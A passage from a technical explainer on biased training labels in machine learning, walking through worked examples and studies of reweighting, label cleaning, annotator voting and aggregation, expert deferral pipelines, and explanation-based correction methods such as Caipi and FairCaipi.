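In the worked example used for Blum and Stangl's theorem, 50% of group A has a positive label. In group B, 48% of people with strong records and 12% of those with weak records have one, although 80% and 20% are qualified. Reweighting B until its average predicted probability is also 50% requires an e^λ of about 2.8 and produces predictions of 72% and 28%. The model then makes the right decisions, but its probabilities are still wrong, because rejecting qualified people at random does not change everyone's odds by the same factor. If the annotator's labels had been correct, the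 algorithm would still predict 72% for people in group B with strong records, although only 48% of them would be qualified.

Jiang and Nachum tested the method on five standard datasets. On the Adult income data, it cut the violation of demographic parity from 0.117 to 0.004 and raised the error rate from 14.2% to 16.5%. On data about crime in American communities, the error rate rose from 11.6% to 30.1%. They measured these errors against the recorded labels, so the increases could reflect real mistakes, corrections of biased labels, or both.

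Another of their tests did measure accuracy against correct labels. They took a set of handwritten digits, changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2", and set the algorithm to correct for this using the true rate of 2s, a tenth of all digits. Accuracy was 88.2% without correction, 96.2% with reweighting and 97.9% for a model trained on the true labels. Reweighting recovered most of the lost accuracy, but it used the true rate of 2s. A developer is in the same position only if they know the rate of qualified people in each group, rather than just hoping that the rates are equal.

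### Removing labels that are probably wrong

A developer can also discard suspicious labels. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023), in *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*, adapted an older technique that looks for labels a model confidently contradicts. They had simulated active learning with biased labels a year earlier. Their version treats each group separately:

1. Fit a model to one group's recorded labels, and predict each person's chance of a positive label from a model trained on other members of the group.
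2. Average the predictions for people with positive labels, and do the same for people with negative labels. These two averages are the thresholds.
3. Remove a negative label if the person's prediction is at or above the positive average. Remove a positive label if the prediction is at or below the negative average.
4. Repeat for the other groups, then train the final model on the labels that remain.

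The developer must know everyone's group, and the chance of an error must depend only on a person's group and target label. The table shows what happens in group B when the second condition holds and when it doesn't. In each case there are 100 people with strong records, 80 of them qualified, and 100 with weak records, 20 of them qualified.

| | Annotator rejects 40% of all qualified people | Annotator rejects 80% of qualified people with strong records, none with weak ones |
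|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels at the start | 40 | 64 |
| Labels removed | 64 | 96 |
| Wrong labels among those removed | 32 | 0 |
| Remaining labels for strong records | All positive | All negative |
| Remaining labels for weak records | All negative | All positive |

In the first case, the group's model predicts 48% for strong records and 12% for weak ones, and the thresholds are 41% and 25%. The method removes every rejection of a strong record, including 20 that were correct, but the final model still learns the right rule. In the second case, the errors are so regular that the group's model learns them as the normal pattern, predicting 16% for strong records and 20% for weak ones, so the correct labels look like mistakes. The method removes 96 correct labels, and the final model accepts only people with weak records.

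The method can also miss a less extreme pattern. If the annotator rejects every graduate of one college, the model predicts a rejection for all of them, so its predictions match the annotator's labels. Li and colleagues acknowledge that errors depending on other characteristics need different methods. Like reweighting, the method would make the same changes even if the annotator in the first column had been right about everyone.

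Li and colleagues ran a simulation in which 40% of qualified people in a minority group were labeled negative and 20% of unqualified people in the majority were labeled positive. Fitting a separate model to each group found more of the wrong labels than fitting a single model to everyone. The single model did worse than random removal for the minority, because the features predicted the label differently in the two groups.

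Li and colleagues also tested labels from real people, who had answered a direct question about whether posts aimed at young adults or older people were hate speech. The reference labels came from a more careful procedure, in which people rated each post on eight aspects of hatefulness and researchers dropped inconsistent raters. The per-group method found more errors than the single model, with similar precision, and reduced the share of hateful posts marked harmless for both groups. Because the reference labels also rest on human ratings, the test could miss prejudices that survived the careful procedure. The researchers evaluated the cleaned labels but not the fairness of a model trained on them.

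*Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning* warns against assuming that a label is wrong because a model has low confidence in it. A model may have low confidence about members of a small group because its training data included few people like them. The paper trains a model on each group, scores everyone with both models, and loosens the thresholds to keep more of the doubtful cases. Scoring group B with group A's model could expose errors that B's model has learned, provided that the features mean the same thing in both groups.

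Influence functions estimate how much each training example changes a model's predictions, so they can also help find suspicious labels. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) flipped 20% of the labels in one class of handwritten digits and found nearly 90% of the flipped labels. Systematic prejudice would probably be harder to find than these artificial errors.

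### Students' results and people's guesses

The dataset of school students' exam results and other people's guesses of those results allows a stricter test. Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, treat the exam result as the fair label because every student had the chance to sit the exam, whereas a rejected job applicant never gets to show how well they would have done the job. The results may still reflect unequal help at home or money for tutors.

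The biased labels in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024) came from participants who each saw profiles of eight students, then ranked the students and predicted their grades. Each profile had a male or female name and details such as study time and alcohol consumption. Some participants first saw three examples, in which two boys had grades of 5 and 10 out of 20 and a girl had 17. Others saw a chart suggesting that absences and other risks hurt boys more. The rest saw neither. In a pilot study that swapped the sex on otherwise identical profiles, people predicted lower grades for some profiles when the student was male, even without such priming, and priming increased the difference in some cases.

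Lenders converted the answers into pass or fail labels in two ways. One used the predicted grade. The other started from the real results, then marked the two lowest-ranked students in each set of eight as failing and the two highest as passing. The data cover 428 girls and 428 boys.

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Passing students marked as failing, by predicted grade | 12% | 23% |
| Failing students marked as passing, by predicted grade | 84% | 54% |
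| Passing students marked as failing, by ranking | 15% | 30% |
| Failing students marked as passing, by ranking | 25% | 9% |

Both conversions reject passing boys about twice as often as passing girls and give girls more undeserved passes. A method that corrects only wrong rejections would leave the undeserved passes uncorrected. The ranking labels are also partly artificial because the middle four students in each set kept their real results.

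The errors depend on study time as well as sex. In the ranking labels, 66 of the 184 boys who studied for less than two hours (36%) passed the exam but were labeled as failing, compared with 16% of the other 244 boys. Most repair methods assume that errors don't depend on features in this way. These errors come from ordinary people following a stereotype about lazy boys.

*Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023), which presented the full dataset, tested existing fairness methods by training them on the guesses and scoring them on the real results. Some methods that did well in the usual evaluation did not do well on the real results.

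### Writing the bias into the model

A developer who knows the annotators' error rates can include them in training. In *ProbLog4Fairness*, Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) write the bias as a short program in ProbLog, a language for logical rules that hold with some probability. A neural network predicts the target label, and the program converts this into a prediction of the label the annotator would record. The conversion uses the straight-line formula from *How to be fair?*, with f as the group's rate of wrong rejection and u as its rate of wrong approval. Training adjusts the network until the converted predictions match the recorded labels. For strong records in group B, they match when the network predicts 80%. The developer then discards the program and uses the network's own predictions to make decisions.

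This approach doesn't require the groups to be equally qualified. In simulations with a real difference between groups, it removed the part of the gap that came from biased labels and left the rest. Methods that enforced demographic parity removed both. However, the developer must supply f and u. If the computer learns them along with the network, several combinations fit the labels equally well, and some leave the bias in place.

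On the student data, Adriaensen and colleagues compared their method with three others. One left out the student's sex, one swapped the labels of borderline boys and girls before training, and one adjusted the finished model to satisfy demographic parity. The researchers trained the models on the human guesses and scored them against the real results using F1, which measures the overlap between predicted passes and real ones. Their method scored higher than all three, and its gap between boys and girls was close to the real one. When they scored the same models against the guesses, the other methods appeared to do better.

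The method still fell short of a model trained on the real results, probably because the guesses contained biases that the program left out. A simpler program that left out wrong approvals worked better than the full one, even though wrong approvals were common. Adriaensen and colleagues suggest that they could not estimate the rates of wrong approvals well from only 67 girls and 82 boys who failed. They also took the error rates from the students' real results, which a developer usually lacks, so the test favored the method.

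### Using the cleaner group's labels

If one group's labels are accurate, they may help to correct the other's. Parikh and colleagues tested this in their 2026 face-image experiments, where only women's outlines had errors. They trained a network to learn each group's outlining style separately and to draw every new outline in the men's style. When half of the women's outlines were shrunken, ordinary training left a gap of 5.5 points between men and women, measured against the correct outlines. The new method reduced the gap to 0.5 points, while demographic parity and equalized odds constraints left it at 5.6 to 5.8. When every woman's outline was wrong, the new method cut the gap from 21.0 points to 8.9.

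On the recorded labels the repair looked like a failure, because the gap there rose slightly, from 11.5 to 12.0 points.

The method requires the developer to know which group has the cleaner labels. When Parikh and colleagues altered 85% of women's outlines and 65% of men's, the method removed only about 2 points of the 9-point gap. In a smaller experiment with one run per method, training on men's images alone left a gap of 1.3 points, compared with 6.4 for the new method and 10.7 for ordinary training on all the images. Faces are an easy case for training on one group, since an outline means the same thing for everyone. In a further run, continuing to train the ordinary model on a small set of correct outlines brought the gap down to 0.5 points. The paper gives the size of that set as 200 images in one place and 1,000 in another.

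### Estimating error rates from trusted labels

Trusted labels, a small set obtained with more care, can also supply the error rates that other methods assume. Suppose the recorded labels are positive for 30% of group B. The developer pays experts to assess a random sample of the group, including people the annotators rejected. The experts find that the annotators rejected 40% of the truly qualified people and approved nobody unqualified. The recorded positives are then the remaining 60% of the qualified people, so the true rate is

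30% / (1 − 40%) = 50%

If the annotators reject a fraction f of qualified people and also approve a fraction u of unqualified people, the formula for the overall share who are qualified becomes (recorded rate − u) / (1 − f − u). A developer who wants only that overall rate can estimate it directly from the experts' sample. The error rates are more useful for training, because they let the developer keep using the thousands of labels that no expert has checked.

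The audit itself has sampling error. Adriaensen and colleagues use a standard inequality to calculate how many truly qualified people it must include. To estimate f within a margin ε with confidence γ, the number is

n ≥ ln(2 / (1 − γ)) / (2ε²)

A margin of 10 points at 95% confidence requires about 184 qualified people. Half the people in group B are qualified, so the experts would have to assess about 370 people there to find that many. The next table shows how that uncertainty affects the correction.

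| Qualified people in the audit | Range for the wrong-rejection rate | Range for B's true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21% to 59% | 38% to 74% |
| 184 | 30% to 50% | 43% to 60% |
| 738 | 35% to 45% | 46% to 55% |

The real uncertainty is usually somewhat smaller than the inequality implies. But the uncertainty grows quickly as the bias gets worse, because the correction divides by a smaller number. If the annotators rejected 80% of qualified people, the recorded rate would be 10%, and with the same 10-point margin, the true rate could be anywhere from 33% to 100%.

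A model's decisions can be less sensitive to error than the rates are. With 184 qualified people in the audit, the corrected share lies between 69% and 96% for strong records and between 17% and 24% for weak ones. An accurate model should accept strong records and reject weak ones anywhere in these ranges. Adriaensen and colleagues likewise found that small errors in the assumed rates did little damage in their simulations.

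Finding suspicious labels may take fewer trusted examples than estimating a rate. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) found that 50 examples could be enough to detect annotators who favoured longer answers or answers that agreed with the user, though it did not test for prejudice against groups. In medicine, *GFLC* (2025) describes a method in which a clinician reviews a few patients' charts and the model learns the pattern of errors from them.

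An audit works only if the experts don't share the annotators' bias. If the experts also underrate qualified people in B, they will confirm many of the wrong rejections, and the correction will be too small. A single rate per group can also be too crude. Correcting all boys in the student data for a 30% rate of wrong rejection would overcorrect those who studied more and undercorrect those who studied little. Estimating a separate rate for each of these two groups to within 10 percentage points would take 368 boys who had passed, but the dataset has only 346.

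## Using several annotators and choosing who labels what

A developer who can't find unbiased experts for an audit could ask several annotators about each case and hope that they correct one another, which works only if they make different mistakes. The developer could also send each case to the annotators most likely to judge it well, but this works only if the developer can tell who is reliable.

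### What a majority vote can fix

Suppose 11 annotators judge the same applicant and their errors are independent. If each is wrong with probability 0.3, the majority is wrong about 8% of the time, but if each is wrong with probability 0.6, that rises to about 75%. With 101 annotators, the 8% falls almost to zero and the 75% rises to 98%. Voting therefore helps only on cases that annotators get right more than half the time.

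An average error rate doesn't reveal which cases those are. In the worked example for Blum and Stangl's theorem, the annotator rejects 40% of qualified people in group B. A pool of annotators could have the same average rate in several ways:

| Chance that an annotator rejects a qualified person in B | Majority's error, 1 annotator | 11 annotators | 101 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% for everyone | 40% | 25% | 2% |
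| 30% for two thirds of people, 60% for the rest | 40% | 30% | 33% |
| 100% for the same 40% of people, 0% for the rest | 40% | 40% | 40% |

*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general rule that as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of situations in which a typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right. In the middle row that share is one third, and adding annotators won't lower it.

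Shared influences also make extra annotators less useful when most annotators are right. If γ is the correlation between any two annotators' votes, the votes of n annotators are only as stable as those of n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent annotators. With a correlation of 0.1, the votes of 101 annotators are about as stable as those of nine independent ones.

Voting can widen a gap between groups. Suppose each annotator approves each person in group A with probability 55% and each person in group B with probability 45%. The gap in approval is 10 points with one annotator, 27 with a majority vote of 11, and 69 with a majority vote of 101. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper limit on the gap. When annotators lean the same way, the limit grows with the square root of their number until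 it reaches 100 points. Like the example, the proof treats votes within a group as independent. Real annotators often agree because an application is clearly strong or clearly weak, and voting then widens the gap less.

More encouragingly, Singer and colleagues also prove that the gap in the majority-vote labels approaches the gap in the target labels as annotators are added, provided enough annotators are reliable about both groups to outweigh the unreliable ones. For example, if some annotators are right 80% of the time and all the others at least 20%, the reliable ones must make up more than half of the pool.

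We can learn less about prejudice from their simulation of small crowds. The gap was larger with fewer than 15 annotators than with more, but no annotator favoured either group. Half of each simulated group merited the favourable label, and the annotators erred equally often in both directions, so the gap must have come from chance and from the rule for breaking ties.

For crowds that do favour a group, Singer and colleagues propose FairCrowd. It raises the level of support needed for a favourable label in one group and lowers it in the other until the demographic parity gap is within a chosen limit. They tried it on predictions of whether 1,000 Florida defendants would reoffend, with 20 people judging each defendant. The correction hardly changed how well the majority's predictions matched the recorded outcomes, although on other data it usually reduced accuracy somewhat. It also relies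 on the assumption that both groups merit favourable labels equally often.

### Inferring reliability from agreement

A majority vote gives every annotator equal weight. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each annotator is without using any correct answers. It gives each annotator a separate error rate for each target label, such as a rate of wrong approval and a rate of wrong rejection. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) identifies its key assumption, which is that annotators' answers are independent once the target label is fixed. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the two calculations that the method alternates, here the second and third steps:

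1. Guess each target label, for instance by majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's answers with the guesses to estimate that annotator's error rates.
3. Recalculate the probability of each target label, giving more weight to annotators who seem more reliable.
4. Go back to the second step until the estimates stop changing.

The method can sometimes distinguish a biased pool of annotators from an accurate one, which is impossible with only one annotator's labels. If three annotators each independently reject 40% of qualified people, they will disagree on 72% of the qualified people, whereas three accurate annotators would never disagree.

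Three is also the smallest number of annotators that works. With three, there are seven unknowns: two error rates for each annotator and the share of people who are qualified. The votes can form eight patterns, and because their frequencies add up to 100%, only seven of those frequencies are independent. Two annotators would leave five unknowns and only three independent frequencies. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) explains that three informative annotators are enough if their errors are independent and the developer specifies which of the two inferred classes is positive. Without that last condition, the same votes could come from annotators who are usually wrong.

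Dawid and Skene's method can work well when annotators' errors are independent. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 annotators, two of whom were wrong more often than right. With five labels per item, the method recovered 94.4% of the correct labels, compared with 87.3% for majority voting. But it needs enough answers from each person. On a set of online comments where many annotators had labelled only a few items, Singer and colleagues found that a majority vote did better than weighting annotators by their estimated error rates.

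A shared prejudice violates the independence assumption. Suppose five annotators judge 100 people in group B, 50 of whom are qualified. Three of them reject the same 20 qualified people, perhaps because all three look down on one college. The other two annotators are right about everyone.

| People in B | Number | Three prejudiced annotators | Two accurate annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, from other colleges | 30 | Approve | Approve |
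| Qualified, from the college | 20 | Reject | Approve |
| Unqualified | 50 | Reject | Reject |

The method starts with the majority vote, which labels only 30 people as qualified. The prejudiced annotators agree with every one of these labels, so their estimated error rate is zero. The accurate annotators approved 20 of the 70 people labeled unqualified, so their estimated rate of wrong approval is 29%. Recalculating the labels with these rates changes nothing, so the procedure stops.

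A different starting guess could lead to the true explanation, but the developer would have no reason to keep that result, because the wrong explanation fits the votes far better. If errors are independent, the wrong explanation requires only two people to have made the same 20 mistakes by coincidence, while the true one requires three.

Researchers now study this problem in groups of AI systems, which can make the same mistakes because they share training data or instructions. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example in which a method that assumes the judges err independently picks the wrong label, even when it is given every judge's correct error rates. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) proposes counting systems that err together as roughly one vote. This would stop the three prejudiced annotators from outvoting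 the two accurate ones. However, the accurate annotators also always agree with each other, so each group would get one vote and the developer would still need outside evidence to break the tie.

### When the same experts train the model and decide the hard cases

The problem can perpetuate itself when a company has no other annotators. In *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022) consider a firm that wants to automate part of its hiring but has no training data. Its employees label the first applications. A classifier learns from those labels and gradually takes over the easier cases, while the same employees keep deciding the harder ones.

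A second model, the deferrer, gives the classifier and each employee a weight for every application. The system uses these weights to choose who decides, then treats the decision as the correct label. The weights then rise for whoever agreed with the decision and fall for the rest.

To show how this can go wrong, Keswani and colleagues suppose that a share α of the experts is biased against group B. These experts are always right about A but only guess about B, so they are right half the time. The remaining experts have the opposite bias. If the system starts by choosing one expert at random, then

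accuracy for A = α + 0.5(1 − α)

accuracy for B = (1 − α) + 0.5α

and the gap is α − 0.5. If 70% of the experts are biased against B, accuracy is 85% for A and 65% for B, a gap of 20 points.

Their Claim 2.3 is that retraining on these decisions does not reduce the gap. This is because the chosen expert's answer becomes the label, so that expert always appears to be right and gains weight. For a case from B, the system has a 70% chance of choosing a biased expert, which lowers its later accuracy for B by 0.3 units, and a 30% chance of choosing an unbiased one, which raises it by 0.7 units. The size of a unit depends on the training settings, but the expected change is always 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.

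This is an average over many possible runs. In any one run, an expert who gains weight is more likely to be chosen again and to gain still more. Early luck could therefore make the system much better or much worse for B.

The claim also depends on using one expert per case. Because the biased experts only guess, their errors tend to cancel out in a larger committee. If the guesses are independent, the majority of 11 randomly chosen experts is right about 85% of the time for B and almost always for A, and with 101 experts the gap between the groups nearly disappears. A firm whose experts only lack knowledge of group B could solve the problem by consulting more of them. But if the biased experts were wrong on 80% of B's cases, a randomly chosen expert would be right only 44% of the time, and larger committees would be right even less often.

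### Matching experts to cases in advance

Keswani and colleagues propose starting with a rough guess about which experts suit which cases. Each expert has a similarity score between 0 and 1 for each group, and these scores set the initial weights. Training then proceeds as before, so experts whose scores were too low can still gain weight.

The initial scores have to be fairly good. In the 70% example, suppose the unbiased experts for each group get a score of 1 and the biased ones a score of γ. The starting gap is 20 points when γ is 1, 18 points when γ is 0.5, and 7 points when γ is 0.1. Halving the weight of the biased experts narrows the gap by only 2 points because so many of B's experts are biased. The paper states that the gap is at least γ/2, which must be a mistake, since it would mean a gap of at least 50 points when γ is 1.

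Another theorem in the paper gives conditions under which a perfectly accurate expert who starts with a low weight can be expected to gain weight. The expert must start with at least about half of an equal share, and the developer must already give accurate experts more than half of the total weight for that group.

The 2022 experiments used simulated experts. One test had two clusters of points and two experts, each of whom was always right about one cluster and right 20% of the time about the other. The system was 92% accurate in a single run that began with scores of 0.6 for the right expert and 0.4 for the wrong one. With equal starting scores, it was 60% accurate.

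Another test used about 25,000 tweets and 40 simulated experts, 30 of them better at judging one dialect and 10 better at judging the other. Each expert was 30 points less accurate outside their own dialect. When the initial scores identified just two suitable experts for each dialect, overall accuracy was 82% to 83%, compared with 79% for random committees of five. The accuracy gap between dialects fell from 21 points to between 16 and 18. It shrank further as the scores identified a larger number of suitable experts, especially with the version of the method that uses the scores only at the start.

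Keswani, Celis and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Closed-Loop Models for Task Allocation*, added a test with real annotators. About 1,000 people had judged whether online comments attacked someone's identity. The researchers gave higher initial scores to annotators who belonged to the group a comment mentioned. They measured success by how often the system would rank a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless comment, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

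| Standard for the correct label | Three methods without matching | Matching used only at the start | Matching used throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of a separate pool of annotators | 60% | 59% | 62% |
| Majority of five annotators from the group mentioned | 64% to 66% | 67% | 71% |

The gains were small when measured against the separate pool's labels. They were larger when measured against the mentioned group's own labels, but the system could choose annotators from the same people whose labels it was scored against, which may have inflated its score. The gains were much larger in the 2023 paper's own simulation, where matching raised accuracy from 41–50% to 79–90%, but each simulated expert was perfect in one area and usually wrong elsewhere.

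### Where the matching information would come from

Keswani and colleagues suggest three sources for the initial scores: employees' fields of expertise, survey questions about annotators' dialect or background, and a small set of posts with known labels. Knowing someone's field helps when experts make mistakes because they don't know the subject. It is less useful against prejudice, since an engineer may be well qualified to judge other engineers and still underrate the women.

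Background is an uncertain guide too. In the survey by Sap and colleagues, annotators' beliefs predicted their ratings of prejudiced posts much better than their race did. The method also requires the developer to know which group each case concerns. Keswani and colleagues warn that wrong initial scores can disrupt the entire training process.

Testing experts on cases with known labels would measure their bias directly, but the developer would again need trusted labels. By the formula that Adriaensen and colleagues use, estimating one expert's error rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 184 cases from each group. All the experts could judge the same 368 cases, but 40 experts would have to supply 14,720 labels. A developer who only wanted to exclude the most prejudiced experts could use fewer labels.

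Overall accuracy is easier to estimate, but it can be misleading. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* assigns the most uncertain cases to the most accurate annotators and proves that this rule minimizes the largest risk of error on any label, provided that the risk rises with the uncertainty of the case and falls with the annotator's accuracy. In simulations, uncertainty sampling with randomly assigned annotators did worse than random sampling in seven of ten comparisons, while choosing cases and annotators together gave the best result in nine of ten.

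Suppose 30% of applicants belong to group B. One annotator labels 98% of applicants in A correctly and 60% in B, while another labels 85% correctly in both groups. The first is more accurate overall (86.6% versus 85%), so the rule would send that annotator the most uncertain cases. In the worked example, those are the people in B with strong records, whom the second annotator would label far more accurately. Measuring accuracy separately for each group would avoid this mistake.

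*Enhancing the Accuracy and Fairness of Human Decision Making* (Valera, Singla and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2018) models bias separately for each group. In its model, judges decide whether to detain defendants, and each judge detains above a risk threshold that can differ by race. Suppose detention is justified only above a 50% risk, and one judge detains white defendants from 50% but Black defendants from 40%. An algorithm given these thresholds can send Black defendants with risks between 40% and 50% to a different judge. It can also limit the difference in release rates between groups.

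The basic result assumes that every judge's thresholds are known. Valera and colleagues also show how to learn them from the judges' decisions, each of which narrows the possible range. If a judge releases a Black defendant with a 35% risk and detains one with a 45% risk, that judge's threshold for Black defendants is between 35% and 45%.

Both versions still make a stronger assumption, that the algorithm and all the judges know each defendant's true risk. A developer who knew the true risks would already have most of the information missing from biased labels. A test on Florida criminal records took the risks from a model trained on recorded reoffending and used fictitious judges. The algorithm could still find fair assignments when half of the judges were racially biased, and it did so more reliably when the pool included both harsh and lenient judges.

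### Seeking out annotators who disagree

On subjective tasks, a developer may want to preserve disagreement instead of finding one correct label. van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, extend active learning to choose an annotator as well as an example. They compared random choice with three rules:

- Choose the annotator who has most often given the label that is rarest so far.
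- Choose the annotator whose earlier examples differ most from the new one.
- Choose the annotator whose labelling record is least like those of the others.

They tested the rules on existing annotations, using a small language model. In one dataset, 172 people had judged whether a chatbot's replies were safe, with an average of 73 judgments per conversation. Choosing uncertain conversations and annotators with the most different earlier examples used 38% fewer annotations than training on the full dataset and raised the F1 score against the majority labels from 59 to 63. Choosing annotators at random used 37% fewer, so most of the reduction came from requesting one judgment at a time, but the F1 score was only 53.

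van der Meer and colleagues also measured how well the model served the tenth of annotators whom it matched worst. Choosing the most unusual annotators brought the model's predictions closest to these people's views but furthest from the overall distribution of views. On two other datasets, with only three or four annotations per item on average, choosing annotators made little difference.

These rules can prevent a majority from outvoting annotators who know a dialect phrase is harmless. But they detect disagreement without establishing who is right. If most annotators recognise an anti-Black post as racist, the worst-served annotators may be the ones who don't. The developer must decide which minority views the model should learn. Companies face the same decision when they average people's preferences to train a chatbot.

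### Asking what other people would say

A simpler approach is to ask the same annotators a different question. In two survey experiments, 1,590 Democrats and Republicans judged whether statements were arguments, then reported how they thought other people would judge them. The systematic difference between the parties was consistently smaller when they predicted other people's judgments than when they gave their own. This approach doesn't need a large pool of annotators or many labels per item, so a developer could use it where the methods of Dawid and Skene or van der Meer and colleagues would have too little data.

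The difference between the parties can shrink without the answers becoming more accurate. Suppose 70% of a set of statements are arguments. Democrats accept 60% as arguments and Republicans accept 40%, but both predict that other people will accept 50%. Using these predictions removes the difference between the parties, but the predictions are further from the truth than the Democrats' own judgments. Predictions can also reproduce a prejudice that annotators from both parties share, because they may correctly expect other people to share it.

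The wording of the question also affects the labels. In Sap and colleagues' dialect experiment, workers said more often that a tweet in African American English could offend someone than that it offended them. The question about others was easy to say yes to because it was about anyone, not most people. A developer who used those answers as labels would have flagged more tweets in the dialect, even though answering that question required workers to look beyond their own reactions.

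## Studies in which people correct a model's decisions and explanations

Researchers can also change the question by showing annotators a model's decision and its reasons and asking what is wrong. A recruiter who underrates women may still object on seeing "female" listed as a reason for rejecting a candidate. If so, a biased person's corrections could make a model fairer than their labels would.

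### How a correction becomes training data

The best-known method of this kind is Caipi, which Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed as an example of what they call explanatory interactive learning. It adds a step to active learning:

1. The algorithm selects an unlabelled example, usually one about which the model is unsure.
2. The person sees the example, the model's prediction and the features that most influenced it.
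3. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label.
4. If the prediction is right but a reason is wrong, the person marks the features that should not have mattered.
5. The program turns each mark into new training examples, called counterexamples, and retrains the model.

Suppose a model correctly labels a message as hockey, but the explanation highlights the sender's address as well as the word "puck". The person marks the address as irrelevant. The program then adds several copies of the message to the training data, all labelled hockey, each with a different address. The original address is now little help in fitting the data, so the model has to rely more on words like "puck".

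Teso and Kersting used an existing technique called LIME to find the influential words. LIME makes many copies of the message with some words removed, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The words with the largest weights become the explanation. These explanations can be arbitrarily bad early in training, so Teso and Kersting suggest hiding them for the first few rounds. That seems wise because people can pick up a model's biases by working with it.

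Users review Caipi's reasons only when they agree with its decision, so a biased user still supplies labels as well as corrections. A correction can also count for much more than a label. If someone marks three features and the program makes five copies for each, that one correction adds 15 training examples.

### The gender-swapped applicant

Heidrich, Slany and colleagues (2023), in *FairCaipi*, adapted the method to fairness. The user judges only whether a protected attribute such as gender influenced the prediction, instead of judging every reason. They define an explanation as biased if being a woman is among the reasons for an unfavourable prediction, or being a man is among the reasons for a favourable one. The counterexample is a copy of the applicant with the gender switched and the outcome unchanged.

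In one example, a bank's model rejects a female biology student's loan application, and the explanation lists her gender as a reason. The loan officer agrees with the rejection, because the student has no job and too little money of her own, but objects to the use of her gender. The program therefore adds a male student to the training data who is otherwise identical and also rejected.

Heidrich and colleagues tested FairCaipi on a standard German credit dataset of 1,000 people, in which 72% of the men and 65% of the women are recorded as good credit risks. They treated 550 cases as labelled and 150 as unlabelled, and kept 300 for testing. Over 100 rounds, the simulated user corrected about 35 labels and 30 explanations, and left about 35 cases unchanged. The table compares the result with a plain model and with Reweighing, an older method that weights the training cases to make the favourable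 label equally common in both groups.

| | Plain model | FairCaipi | Reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | 0.089 | 0.045 | 0.000 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0.051 | 0.030 | 0.124 |
| Gap in wrong approvals | 0.262 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| Equalized odds gap (average of the previous two) | 0.157 | 0.091 | 0.182 |
| Accuracy | 73% | 76% | 72% |

FairCaipi narrowed every gap, while Reweighing eliminated the gap it was designed to close but widened the equal opportunity gap. But a test set of 300 would contain only about 93 women, so changing the decision for four of them would halve the demographic parity gap. FairCaipi also received 100 more labelled cases, and it is unclear from the paper whether the plain model received them too. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from having more data.

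This test simulated the user with a fixed rule instead of a person. The rule triggered an objection whenever gender moved the prediction score by more than 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is stricter than most people would be. The dataset's labels determined whether each prediction was right. The simulated user therefore never approved a biased reason or gave a label that differed from the dataset's.

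Heidrich and colleagues also present FairCaipi as a way to detect human bias. The program would show the user several fairness measures before and after each round, and warn the user if a correction, or a failure to make one, had made them worse. The researchers designed this part but did not test it, and say that it needs user studies. Such studies might miss one weakness, which is that the program calculates the measures on the same labelled data that the user keeps adding to, and all of the measures except demographic parity depend on those labels. A user who rejected creditworthy women could therefore make a discriminatory model look fair and never see a warning.

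### When the labels are biased too

The worked example for Blum and Stangl's theorem can show what FairCaipi would do with a prejudiced annotator. Of 1,000 applicants, 350 in group A and 150 in group B have strong records. The labels are positive for 280 of the 350 (80%) but only 72 of the 150 (48%), because the annotator rejects 40% of the qualified people in B. A model trained on these labels accepts strong records in A and rejects them in B. Suppose its explanations always list the applicant's group.

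The same annotator now reviews all 500 decisions. By the annotator's labels, 280 of the approvals in A and 78 of the rejections in B are right, so the annotator is asked about the reasons only in these cases. Each objection adds one person from the other group who has a strong record and the same outcome.

| Reasons to which the annotator objects | Positive labels for strong records in A | Positive labels for strong records in B | Decision for strong records in B |
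|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 48% | Reject |
| Only "rejected for being in B" | 65% | 48% | Reject |
| Only "approved for being in A" | 80% | 82% | Accept |
| Both | 65% | 82% | Accept |

A biased annotator can therefore repair the model without changing any biased labels, but only by objecting to A's advantage. Objecting just to the discrimination against B adds rejected people to A and does nothing for B, because the program keeps the outcome and changes only the group. An annotator who notices unfair rejections but takes approvals for granted would leave B no better off.

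The counterexamples would be the same even if the annotator had been right about everyone and fewer people in B were qualified. The model would then accept people in B who mostly aren't qualified. Like the repair methods that enforce equal rates, FairCaipi assumes, without testing this, that the difference between the groups is unfair.

### Balanced errors in picture classification

Three years later, *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) tested Caipi on photographs. The model had to classify the person in each picture as a man or a woman, a task in which models often rely on the background. Ready-made outlines of the people replaced feedback from a user, and everything outside an outline counted as irrelevant. Caipi added copies of pictures, with their backgrounds altered, to the training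 data. A second method penalised the model during training if its predictions were sensitive to the background, and a third combined the two.

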